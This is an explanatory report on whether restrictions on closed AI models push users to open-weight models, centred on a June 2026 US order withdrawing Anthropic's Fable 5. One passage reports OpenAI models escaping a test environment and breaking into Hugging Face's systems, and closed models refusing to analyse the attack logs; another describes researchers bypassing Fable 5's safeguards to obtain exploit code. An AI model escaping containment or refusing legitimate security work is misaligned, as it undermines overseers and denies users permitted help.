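# Open-weight AI as a response to restrictions on closed models, and its effect on the pace of capability research

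## Open and closed models, and the argument that restriction backfires

A company that has trained an AI model can release it in two main ways. It can keep the model on its own computers and let people use it only through its own service, such as an app or a paid connection, as Anthropic does with Claude and Google with Gemini. This is called a closed model. Or it can publish files containing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, for anyone to download, run and modify. This is called an open-weight model.

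Users of a closed model can lose access to it. Its developer may hold it back as too dangerous or refuse to serve certain countries, or a government may order the developer to switch it off. In June 2026, a US order led Anthropic to withdraw its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 18 days. Some users respond by moving to open-weight models, which no one can take from them. Many people conclude that restricting closed models backfires because it strengthens open models, which then speed up AI research and make dangerous abilities permanently available.

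### Weights, hosting and downloading

During training, software repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to improve its outputs. Running the finished model means turning a user's text into numbers and doing arithmetic on them with the weights. Anyone who holds the weights, a description of the model's structure and a program to run it has the model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the weights costs almost nothing.

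Users of a hosted model never hold its weights. They send requests to the developer's servers, which run the model and return only its replies. OpenAI's and Anthropic's servers are typically in the United States, so, as Tech Policy Press points out, people abroad can use the models without the technology leaving the country. The developer can filter requests, keep logs, ban accounts, change the model or turn it off.

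Users who download a model choose which machines run it, and the developer sees none of the computation. They also pay for that computation. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted on the release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, that its files total 1.56 terabytes. According to Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026), the most capable version needs a cluster of Nvidia chips worth several million dollars. People without such hardware can rent the model from a cloud company that has downloaded it. That company can also refuse them, but others can host the same files.

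The release of a model's weights cannot be undone. Sites such as Hugging Face, the main exchange for open models, can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual misusers, but copies remain on private disks and other sites. The operator of a closed model can also fix a flaw for every user at once, while people who downloaded a flawed open model may run it for years. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) add in *Beyond the Binary* that licences are a poor substitute for control, citing allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

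Publication also weakens safeguards, the measures a developer takes against misuse. Filters, monitoring and account bans run on the host's servers and do not come with the download. Trained refusals do come with it, but a user can remove them by fine-tuning, or training the model further on a smaller set of examples. Closed weights are safer from this only while they stay secret, since a thief could fine-tune a stolen copy. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025.

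### Open-weight and open-source

Strictly, an open-source model comes with its training data and code as well as its weights, so that outsiders can study how it was made and rebuild it, but journalists and companies often use the term for any downloadable model. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, says people should be free to use, study, modify and share an open-source AI system for any purpose. Its definition requires the weights, the full training code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. If the developer cannot share the data, a complete description of it is enough.

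Most downloadable models fall short of this, and some have restrictive licences. Lambert (2026), a researcher who has built several open models, describes that year's licences in the lecture *Open Language Models*. DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen have permissive licences that let anyone modify and resell them. Moonshot requires companies that sell access to Kimi K3 to sign a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million.

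Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models of 2026. The main developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models and is also known as Zhipu and Knowledge Atlas. In the United States, Meta and Nvidia publish large models, while Google (Gemma) and OpenAI (gpt-oss) publish smaller ones and keep their best models closed. Mistral, in France, is the best-known European developer. A few research groups, including the Allen Institute for AI (OLMo) and EleutherAI (Pythia), release data and code along with the weights.

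Most of the benefits that supporters claim for open weights come from users having their own copy of the model. People who run a model on their own machine don't have to send their queries to anyone. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Gladstein (2026) draws on experience training activists for the Human Rights Foundation to argue that dissidents cannot safely use closed models, because the company can read their queries and a government can demand them. Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone are still too weak to run the assistants that activists need.

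Businesses care more about control. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* explains that they can keep one version of an open model for as long as they like, run it without an internet connection and hold their data in house. Hugging Face relied on this control in July 2026, after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into its systems. Closed models refused to analyse the attack logs on security grounds, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), so the company used open models that it could run itself.

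Scientists can examine the internals of an open model, which they can't do with a model available only through a hosted service. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, calls open models "a lifeline for academic research", including Artzi's own work at Cornell. Anyone with modest means can also adapt an open model, for instance to a minority language or to medical note-taking.

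### The argument in five claims

The fullest policy statement of the backfire argument comes from Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*. When Washington shows that access can vanish overnight, they reason, foreign governments and businesses learn that relying on American AI is a risk. They look for alternatives, and the most available ones are Chinese and open. Graylin and Rosenwasser worry chiefly about the American economy. The version that concerns safety and the pace of research needs more steps:

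1. A restriction removes access to a closed model.
2. The people affected switch to an open-weight model instead of doing without.
3. Their switching strengthens open developers, through money, talent and the shared work of outsiders who test and improve the models.
4. The stronger open releases that result speed up capability research, the work of making models able to do more.
5. Those releases also spread risky capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, to people whom no developer can monitor or cut off.

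Claims 4 and 5 both depend on the first three, but not on each other. Any of the five can be false while the rest are true.

A restriction may remove less access than the headlines suggest. According to Anthropic's statement announcing the June withdrawal of Fable 5, quoted in Willison (2026), all of the company's other models remained available. A customer who lost Fable 5 could switch to an older Claude the same evening.

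When a closed model is restricted, its users may wait or go to another closed provider instead of switching to an open model. Japan suggested after the June order that it might turn to OpenAI for help with cyber defence, according to *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026). People may also switch to open models for reasons unrelated to any restriction, such as price. Gordon reports that a million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one) cost $50 for Fable 5 and $3.48 for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (Axios, 2026) reported that companies were already leaving premium models for cheaper Chinese ones before Kimi K3 appeared. Displacement, the move from a restricted closed model to an open one, therefore includes only users who would have stayed with the closed model if it had not been restricted.

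Developers earn nothing when someone downloads an open model. Tech Policy Press cites figures from Mozilla that put open models at about a third of AI use but only four percent of revenue. Developers also cannot always serve the customers they attract. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Volunteers can improve software by giving their time, but Artzi points out that training a model also takes hardware and energy that someone must pay for. Open developers do gain attention and feedback from users, and Lambert, in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, thinks Chinese labs first published their weights for this reason.

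The opposite of the fourth claim may even be true. According to The Decoder, Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, calls open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because he thinks they slow investment in AI. In Lambert's account, cheap open models squeeze the closed labs' profit margins, which leaves the labs less to spend on the next model, and investors who expect lower profits put in less money. On this view, open releases slow progress at the frontier (the most capable models in existence at a given date) even as they speed the spread of AI through the economy. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) counters that free substitutes threaten little if customers keep paying for frontier capabilities, so Ball cannot hold both that the frontier stays valuable and that open weights will eliminate the investment behind it. This objection limits the slowing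 effect but does not establish that open releases speed up progress at the frontier.

The fifth claim fails if the open model lacks the dangerous ability, or if its release adds little to what people could already do. Researchers call this added risk marginal risk. Lambert believes that even if Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos in July 2026, the damage would have been relatively minor, but expects this to stop being true of later models.

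If all five claims hold, the restriction does some harm. It backfires only if the harm it adds by strengthening open models is greater than the harm it prevents by keeping the closed model from people who would misuse it. Much of the effect of open models counts toward neither side of this comparison, because their developers would have released them anyway.

A restriction can also be useless without backfiring. In Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opponent of the June order argued that an export control works only on something that exists in one place, and that comparable capabilities were already appearing elsewhere. If so, *P* is close to zero, but *A* may be as well.

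### Restriction by a lab and by a state

Both terms depend on who imposes the restriction. A lab that withholds its own model decides who can use it and when to ease the restriction. Before the June order, Anthropic had kept its Mythos model from the general public and offered it through an early-access programme, Project Glasswing, which according to Gordon reached institutions in about 15 countries. mtslive observes in *Moonshot's Red Queen* that the company lost revenue by doing this. Competitors' products stay on sale in the meantime, so the nearest substitute for a withheld model may well be another closed one. Competition also limits what one lab's restraint can achieve, since a rival may release the same capability a month later.

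A government can restrict several companies at once. After its order to Anthropic, the US government asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). A foreign customer then gains little by moving from one American supplier to another, which makes a switch to open models more likely. Government restrictions can also prompt customers who still have access to switch. The consultant Paul Triolo told Gordon that companies and governments would reconsider which models to build on, now that a government had restricted one by nationality. Three days after the order, the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day* (2026) presented the order as a reason to build open European alternatives. Customers who switch for this reason are protecting themselves against future cut-offs, so the shift to open models can continue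 after the original restriction ends.

### Who makes the argument and who rejects it

Many of the people in this debate have money at stake. Chip makers sell more when there are more models to run, and closed labs earn their revenue from exclusive access, so a company's business largely predicts its position, as Axios noted. The prediction is imperfect, since OpenAI and Google, though not Anthropic, signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restricting open models. By August the letter had more than 270 signatories, including several large investment firms.

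Security specialists and advocates of open models make the backfire case most directly. Niels Provos, who led security teams at Google and Stripe, said in Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window* that the June order gave companies everywhere a reason to adopt Chinese open-weight models. Ball does not favor a world run on open weights, but he guessed in an interview with Interconnects that growing outside control over AI companies would be "profoundly good for open weight AI" in the long run. He accepts the middle of the argument but denies the fourth claim.

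Investors and their allies stress competition, and their best point is that the US government can slow American labs while Chinese rivals carry on. Civil-liberties writers object to the restriction itself. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which won recognition in the 1990s that "code is speech" by fighting export controls on encryption software, argues that depriving the public of the best AI threatens rights without making anyone safer. In the terms used above, the EFF is mainly claiming that *P* is small.

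Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the most prominent sceptic of open weights. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement, he denied ever seeking a ban on open models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He objects to the dangerous ones, which their developers can neither monitor nor withdraw. He also doubts that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

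Another argument for restriction is that a delay is useful even if open models eventually catch up. Closed models have stayed some months ahead of open ones for years. The blogger Scott Alexander is neutral on open weights and against spending political effort on a ban, but in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* he counts that lead as time to see a danger coming and prepare for it. Lambert, who opposes bans on open models, agrees that it is much safer for the best models to spend several months under closed, controlled access before open ones match them.

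## The June 2026 withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Friday, 12 June 2026, a government order took a generally available AI model out of use for the first time, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The model was Anthropic's Fable 5, which had been on sale for three days. The episode is a useful test of whether users switch when they lose a closed model, because everyone lost it at the same moment. However, a strong and cheap open-weight model came out the following week, which makes the result harder to interpret.

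### The order of 12 June

Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, for defensive security work.

The government's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter required it to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. In *当Fable 5全球下架，GLM 5.2逼近Opus 4.8“意义重大”*, the Chinese journalist 赵 relays a Bloomberg report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a section of the Export Administration Regulations and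 an "unacceptable risk" that foreign military intelligence agencies would use the models. Anthropic would need a licence to give any foreigner access, and faced civil and criminal penalties for doing so without one.

The order allowed Americans to keep using both models, but it took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls for checking nationality. A company with such controls could obey a similar order without cutting off its American users.

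### The disputed reasons

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic later traced it to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic and the government disagreed about how much this mattered. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, and several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from Moonshot. Every model it tested could write the exploit code, even its own small Haiku 4.5. If that is right, attackers could already get what the reported technique provided by downloading an open-weight model, so the order did not keep it from them. A brokerage report that 赵 quotes, which relies on press reports, says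 the Amazon researchers also got past the safeguards on Mythos and reached material considered a threat to national security, which would be more serious.

Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and had an interest in the outcome. The government's worry also had some basis, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people, so a broad enough failure of Fable's safeguards would give the public access to those abilities. Anthropic said the Amazon technique came nowhere near this, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. It added that no developer can yet prevent every narrow jailbreak, and that applying the same standard to every developer would halt new releases across the industry.

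Anthropic objected to the lack of a transparent legal process, but did not deny that the government should be able to block unsafe models. Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary security vetting of advanced models, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (ABC News, 2026).

### The return of the models

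On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, while Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable to everyone. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for future models, and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) cites a letter seen by Reuters in which Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Customers therefore had no assurance that their renewed access to the model would last.

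Users also got a more restricted product. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests, which went to the older Opus 4.8 instead. Subscribers could spend only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and would soon have to buy credits to use it at all. Some users complained about both changes. Users who left Claude in July may have been reacting to these changes rather than to the June order.

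### Customer approval for GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, the White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

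OpenAI opened a limited preview on 26 June to about 20 government-approved companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had expected to stagger the release but not to need approval for each customer. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected that such a process "keeps the best tools from users" and should not become the default. It complied because it thought this was the quickest route to a broad release, which followed on 9 July after tests by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

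Officials and the company described the arrangement as voluntary. A White House official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the June executive order rules out mandatory licensing. OpenAI nevertheless held GPT-5.6 back for 13 days at the government's request. Unlike the withdrawal of Fable 5, the delay did not take away a tool people relied on, and GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. But customers looking for a new American model to replace Fable 5 could not get GPT-5.6 during the delay, and they had now seen the government intervene twice in two weeks.

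### The fall on OpenRouter

For evidence of switching, commentators most often cite a figure from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hundreds of models from different companies. The combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter fell from 55 percent in January to 33 percent in June, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek then passed Google on 3 August to lead in weekly requests, after Google had led for 51 weeks.

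Hürriyet Daily News dates the order to "early June", which makes the June figure look like a result of it. The order actually came on 12 June, more than five months into the decline. A blog post, *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), breaks June down by week, allowing a better test. The table gives its figures for each developer's share of the text that users sent to models through OpenRouter, measured in tokens. The combined rows are sums of those figures.

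| | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| These three combined | 33.0% | 32.3% | 29.7% | 29.4% |
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent combined | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| All traffic, in trillions of tokens | 24 | 29 | 32 | 32 |

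The three American companies' share had already fallen to 33 percent by the week before Fable 5 came out, so the whole of the well-known fall happened before the order. Their share dropped about three more points in the two weeks after the order, and at most that further drop could be due to the withdrawal, based on this series.

Even those three points are doubtful. Anthropic's share had risen in the week of 9 June because Fable 5 was new, so some of its later loss was the end of that temporary rise. OpenAI's share rose by 1.6 points over the same two weeks, so some of the people who left Anthropic may have gone to another closed provider. The combined share of the five Chinese developers in the table, which mostly publish their weights, fell from 67.6 percent of traffic in the week of the order to 65.8 percent two weeks later. GLM gained share while DeepSeek, MiniMax and Tencent lost it,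 which suggests that many users moved from one open model to another.

The blog's figures are rough. It lists GLM's share as zero in early June, although its own daily counts imply nearly two percent. The listed shares also add up to almost 100 percent in the first two weeks but only 95 percent in the last. The Chinese developers' combined share falls slightly as listed and rises by about 1.5 percentage points if every week is rescaled to 100 percent, but neither change amounts to a rush to open models.

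### GLM-5.2 and the price of open models

*Quantitative Analysis* itself interprets the data differently, concluding that GLM took Anthropic's share. The timing makes this seem plausible. Z.ai gave GLM-5.2 to its coding subscribers on 13 June, the day after the order, and published the weights on 16 June (Willison 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*).

The order cannot have prompted the development of GLM-5.2, since a model of this size takes months to train. A Chinese report of 14 June, 新智元's *Fable 5突遭下架，GLM-5.2全量开放* (2026), mentions that some users had already been testing it for about two days. But the report presents the wider release as China's answer to the American shutdown, so the order probably helped Z.ai with publicity.

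The blog's daily counts show that GLM traffic surged after the release of GLM-5.2, not immediately after the order that removed Fable 5. The older GLM-5.1 had been handling about 63 billion tokens a day. On Monday, 15 June, the first working day after the order, it handled 50 billion, when it should have gained traffic if users had switched to whatever open model was available. GLM traffic jumped to 262 billion tokens on 16 June, when GLM-5.2 began to appear on OpenRouter, and reached 600 billion the next day. Most of this first surge went to the old model, perhaps because software sent requests there automatically while the new one was coming online. The counts cannot rule out that some customers wanted to leave on 12 June but waited for a good enough substitute.

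Chinese models had also gained usage quickly in early 2025, when no government had withdrawn a closed American model. Their share of the world market rose from 3 to 13 percent within two months of the release of DeepSeek's R1, according to RAND figures that the blog takes from Reuters. A capable and cheap open release can evidently shift a lot of usage by itself. Lambert had predicted an "explosion in usage" once open models could match Claude Opus 4.5 at coding, and he argues in Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* that they had now reached that point.

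GLM-5.2 was close in some respects to Opus 4.8, the best Claude model still on sale. On FrontierSWE, a test of long programming tasks, it scored 74.4 against Opus 4.8's 75.1, but on the harder SWE-Marathon it scored only half as much. GLM-5.2 was also far cheaper. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* gives its price as $4.40 per million output tokens, less than a tenth of Fable 5's. The saving on a finished task is smaller than the list price suggests, because models differ in how much text they generate. *Quantitative Analysis* puts GLM-5.2 at about 42,000 tokens per task, roughly the same as Opus 4.8 but well over twice as many as GPT-5.5.

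Investors also seem to have been thinking about price. Zhipu's shares jumped on 15 June, the first trading day after the order, and *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source* (Chang, 2026) linked GLM-5.2's release to users displaced by the rising prices of American models. Price was still the main factor on OpenRouter in August, weeks after Fable 5 returned. The investor Tunguz calculated that six models carried 80 percent of the volume in the week of 10 August, at a blended price of 50 cents per million tokens, compared with $20 for Fable 5.

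Closed models' share of OpenRouter traffic fell from about 60 percent in March to about 40 percent by mid-June, with open models making up the rest, according to Dirac's *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026). Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* credits Chinese open models with nearly tripling the service's total volume since March. When total volume grows this fast, a company's share can fall even if it loses no customers. Anthropic's models handled about 4.6 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the first week of June, before Fable 5 was available, and about 5.6 trillion in the last week, when Fable 5 was offline.

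Fable 5's return on 1 July could have provided a second test by showing whether displaced users went back, but the weekly series ends two days too early. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026) put open-weight models at 69.1 percent of OpenRouter's volume in mid-July, counting only the models named in its data. That figure does not suggest a large move back to closed models, but it would be much the same if few people had left because of the order.

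### Customers outside OpenRouter

OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily. They use the service because it offers many models through one connection, and switching may take no more than editing a name in a settings file. The figures exclude companies that buy Claude directly from Anthropic.

An estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures gives a different picture of the market. According to the estimate, three providers handle roughly 88 percent of the AI requests that US enterprises send from their working software. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) cites this figure as a warning about concentration. Its author works for Reflection, which develops open-weight models and would gain from a less concentrated market. The estimate dates from 2025, so it cannot show how enterprises reacted to the order, but it does show that open models played a small part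 in American business the year before.

Vercel, a web hosting company, runs a service similar to OpenRouter and published its June data in the *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026). Open-weight developers had 29 percent of the service's tokens but less than 4 percent of spending. Their token share was up from 11 percent in April, so here too the growth had started before the order. Anthropic had 32 percent of tokens and 61 percent of spending, down from 65 percent of spending in May. Because total spending rose by 27 percent in June, Anthropic's smaller share was still worth about 19 percent more than in May at list prices, even though its newest model was unavailable for most of the month.

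Vercel's data also give an indication of how much usage the order could have displaced. In its four days on the service, Fable 5 reached 22 requests for every 100 that went to Opus 4.8. That was fast for a new model, but most of Anthropic's customers had not yet built anything around it, and they could still use Opus 4.8. *Quantitative Analysis* reports that the research firm Forrester expected Anthropic's direct losses to be small for the same reason. The June case is therefore a weak test of what would happen if a government withdrew a model that businesses had depended on for a year, or all of a company's models at once.

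### Replacement or hedging

Half of the developers in Mozilla's 2026 survey used both open and closed models, while 29 percent used only open models and 21 percent used only closed ones. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, but its survey found that open models reach production less often than closed ones, by 12 percentage points. Developers most often complained about computing costs, security and compliance, and maintenance. Only 17 percent said that the models were not good enough.

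A developer who tries an open model but keeps paying for Claude has not replaced Claude. The developer may be sending easy work to the cheaper model, or keeping it as a backup in case Claude becomes unavailable. Vercel's figures fit the first explanation well. Its customers used cheap models for high-volume work but not where mistakes would be serious, so Anthropic took at least 72 percent of spending on coding agents, back-office agents and app generation. Some products use both kinds of model in one task. The AI Daily Brief describes a legal tool in which an open GLM model does the work with advice from Claude Opus, a combination that beat Opus alone at a fraction of the cost.

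The order seems to have encouraged companies to arrange backups more than to replace the models they were using. Oren Michels, who runs Barndoor AI, told Hürriyet Daily News that relying on one frontier model makes a product "a whole lot less reliable", and that no large company now buys from only one lab. Haitham Mengad, a music start-up founder who had been using Fable 5, called its removal "a powerful moment" for seeing open models as an alternative. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommended that companies check for export-control risk before buying AI services. The AI Daily Brief said it would be "wildly overstating it" to say that everyone switched, but that boards were seriously discussing models they could run themselves. These are statements of interest and intention from people whom journalists and commentators chose to quote. About one in eight of Vercel's enterprise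 customers was running an open-weight model in production in June.

Open developers gain less from customers who keep their models as a backup than from customers who replace closed models with them. A customer who keeps DeepSeek in reserve sends it little traffic and, judging by Vercel's 4 percent, hardly any money. But that customer has already connected the open model and tested it on real work, so can switch more easily next time. A second order, which Lutnick has said is possible, could therefore displace many more users than the first.

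### Western open-weight releases in the autumn

A restriction could also strengthen open models by persuading more companies to publish weights. Several Western companies published weights in the following months. In early July, Hürriyet Daily News reported that Mistral was largely alone among Western companies in championing open models and that Meta had stepped back from them. By September, Mozilla reported that a major US lab had returned to open weights. On 7 October, *The West's open-source AI race kicks into high gear* (Capelouto, 2026) reported several releases by Western technology companies within a week.

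The order may have influenced these decisions. Three or four months is rather short for training a large model from scratch, but it is plenty of time to change a release plan, because a company can publish the weights of a finished model almost at once. The withdrawal also gave advocates of open weights a good example. The World Economic Forum article lists regulatory action against a few closed labs among the shocks that could spread to every business built on their models, and Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch".

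Competition with China explains the releases better than fear of another shutdown does. Chinese developers' models already handled about two thirds of OpenRouter's traffic in the week before the order, so American companies that wanted those users had reason enough to publish weights. Microsoft's July open letter was about American leadership, as its title shows, and the World Economic Forum article urges countries to build open models because the best ones are now predominantly Chinese. Fear of another shutdown would more likely lead to new projects outside the United States, since American developers are all subject to the same government. A new European developer like the one the French AI and Digital Council wanted would need far longer than one autumn to produce a competitive model.

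Chinese developers may also stop releasing their best models openly. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Hürriyet Daily News that if models at the level of Mythos are considered risky, "China will also not want them to be open".

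## Country blocks, bans and refusals

The June 2026 order lasted 18 days and left most of Anthropic's models on sale, so few customers needed a replacement. Other restrictions have cut off more access or lasted longer. Italy blocked ChatGPT for most of April 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic have each shut out customers in China, and closed models sometimes refuse requests that people have good reasons to make. The best-documented response to the Italian and Chinese blocks was to find a way to keep using the closed model, while the clearest move to open weights came after a refusal.

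### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Italy's data protection authority announced its ban on ChatGPT on 31 March 2023, and the ban took effect the next day. The authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models. OpenAI responded to these concerns, and ChatGPT returned in late April. The ban gave economists a natural experiment, because everyone in Italy lost the service at once while people in neighbouring countries kept it.

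Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared about 1,800 users in Italy with 6,400 in Austria and France. They measured how each group's output changed from the Monday and Tuesday before the ban to the Monday and Tuesday after it, then subtracted the change in Austria and France from the change in Italy. This removes the effect of anything that affected all three countries equally, such as the approach of Easter, and leaves the estimated effect of the ban.

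The paper's preferred measure of output was releases, which are finished versions of a program that a developer publishes for others to install. Among Italians who listed a company or other organisation on their profile, the chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, against an average of 2.4 percent, which is the 50 percent drop in output that the paper reports. The sample has fewer than a thousand such Italians, so about a dozen fewer people published a release each day. Total activity and two broader measures of output did not change significantly, and users with no listed organisation showed no effect. Over the next three working days, the difference in releases disappeared.

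Kreitmeir and Raschky attribute the quick recovery to people getting round the block. The easiest method was a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day of the ban, an index of Google searches about VPNs in Italy rose by about half its full range compared with an estimate based on other EU countries. Use of Tor bridges, which are unlisted entry points to a network that hides its users' location, was about 9 percent higher over the week. These figures cover everyone in Italy, not just programmers, and don't measure how many people got back into ChatGPT.

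A larger study did not reproduce the 50 percent figure. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which replaces the earlier paper, used data on more than 36,000 GitHub users, added Spain to the comparison and found no significant effect on overall output. Less experienced users were about 10 percent more likely to do productive work on the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their changes. One explanation is that ChatGPT often gave wrong answers about code at the time, and beginners were slow to spot them. More experienced users did slightly less routine work, such as fixing reported bugs. A separate study, *Beyond Code* (2025), estimates that productivity in Italy fell by 8.7 percent immediately after the ban, and notes that VPN use can make such estimates too small. On the broader measures, losing ChatGPT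 had little or no effect on Italian programmers' output, at least in the first few days.

Kreitmeir and Raschky did not measure moves to other AI models, but few good open models existed, so a large move to them is unlikely. The weights of Meta's first LLaMA model had leaked only the month before, and no downloadable model came close to ChatGPT. Programmers could also still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology that the ban did not cover. The Italian case is therefore good evidence that people look for a way around a block, but it provides almost no evidence of what they would do if a strong open model were available.

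### OpenAI's 2024 block on China

OpenAI had never offered ChatGPT in mainland China or Hong Kong, but programmers there could often reach its API, which lets other software send requests to its models. In June 2024 OpenAI told them that it would block this traffic from 9 July. The journalist Lu writes in *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China* that the block mostly affected companies whose apps ran on OpenAI's models, and Chinese AI developers who trained their own models on its outputs.

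Chinese companies began competing for these customers within days. Dong (2024) reports that Baidu offered them as many free tokens as they had been using at OpenAI, while Alibaba offered 22 million and Zhipu 150 million. Tencent, SenseTime, Moonshot and others offered free "moving packages" to help customers transfer their software. Lu explains that the cost of transferring had been the main obstacle to changing models, so these offers could have led more customers to switch.

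But the companies were offering hosted services, not weights, so customers who accepted would still depend on a provider's servers. The free tokens were credit for using those servers, and Baidu's ERNIE was then as closed as OpenAI's models. Alibaba did have a respectable open model, Qwen2, which had just topped a Hugging Face leaderboard and which state media were celebrating. But Alibaba still offered the stranded customers tokens on its cloud.

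Customers could also keep using OpenAI's models. On 25 June, the day many developers learned of the block, Microsoft published a guide to moving from OpenAI to its Azure cloud service, which sold the same models to companies in China. Yicai Global's *Microsoft to Stop Azure OpenAI Service for Individual Developers in China* reports that Microsoft ended this service for individuals on 21 October 2024, citing regulatory requirements, but kept it for businesses. Individuals could still use a VPN or a reseller that passed their requests on to OpenAI. Lu notes that a reseller was generally cheaper than paying for a VPN and a separate OpenAI account.

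Lu had heard little from customers about the offers, and found developers on social media unconvinced that local models could replace OpenAI's right away. These developers had already put up with VPNs, resellers' fees and unreliable connections rather than use a Chinese model, which is good evidence that they thought OpenAI's models were much better. One Chinese media outlet estimated that local models could replace GPT in 80 percent of common uses, but Lu could not tell how it got that number.

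Lu also compares the block with Google's withdrawal of its search engine from China in 2010. Baidu's share of the search market rose from under 60 percent in early 2009 to over 70 percent in mid-2010. Some of that rise probably came before Google left, but the comparison shows that a closed domestic rival can gain the most when a foreign company leaves for good.

### Anthropic's 2025 exclusion of Chinese-owned firms

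Anthropic did not allow customers in China, but Chinese companies were reaching Claude through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), published on 4 September, extended the ban to any company more than 50 percent owned by companies from an unsupported region, wherever it operates. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that these companies might use Claude's outputs to train competing models.

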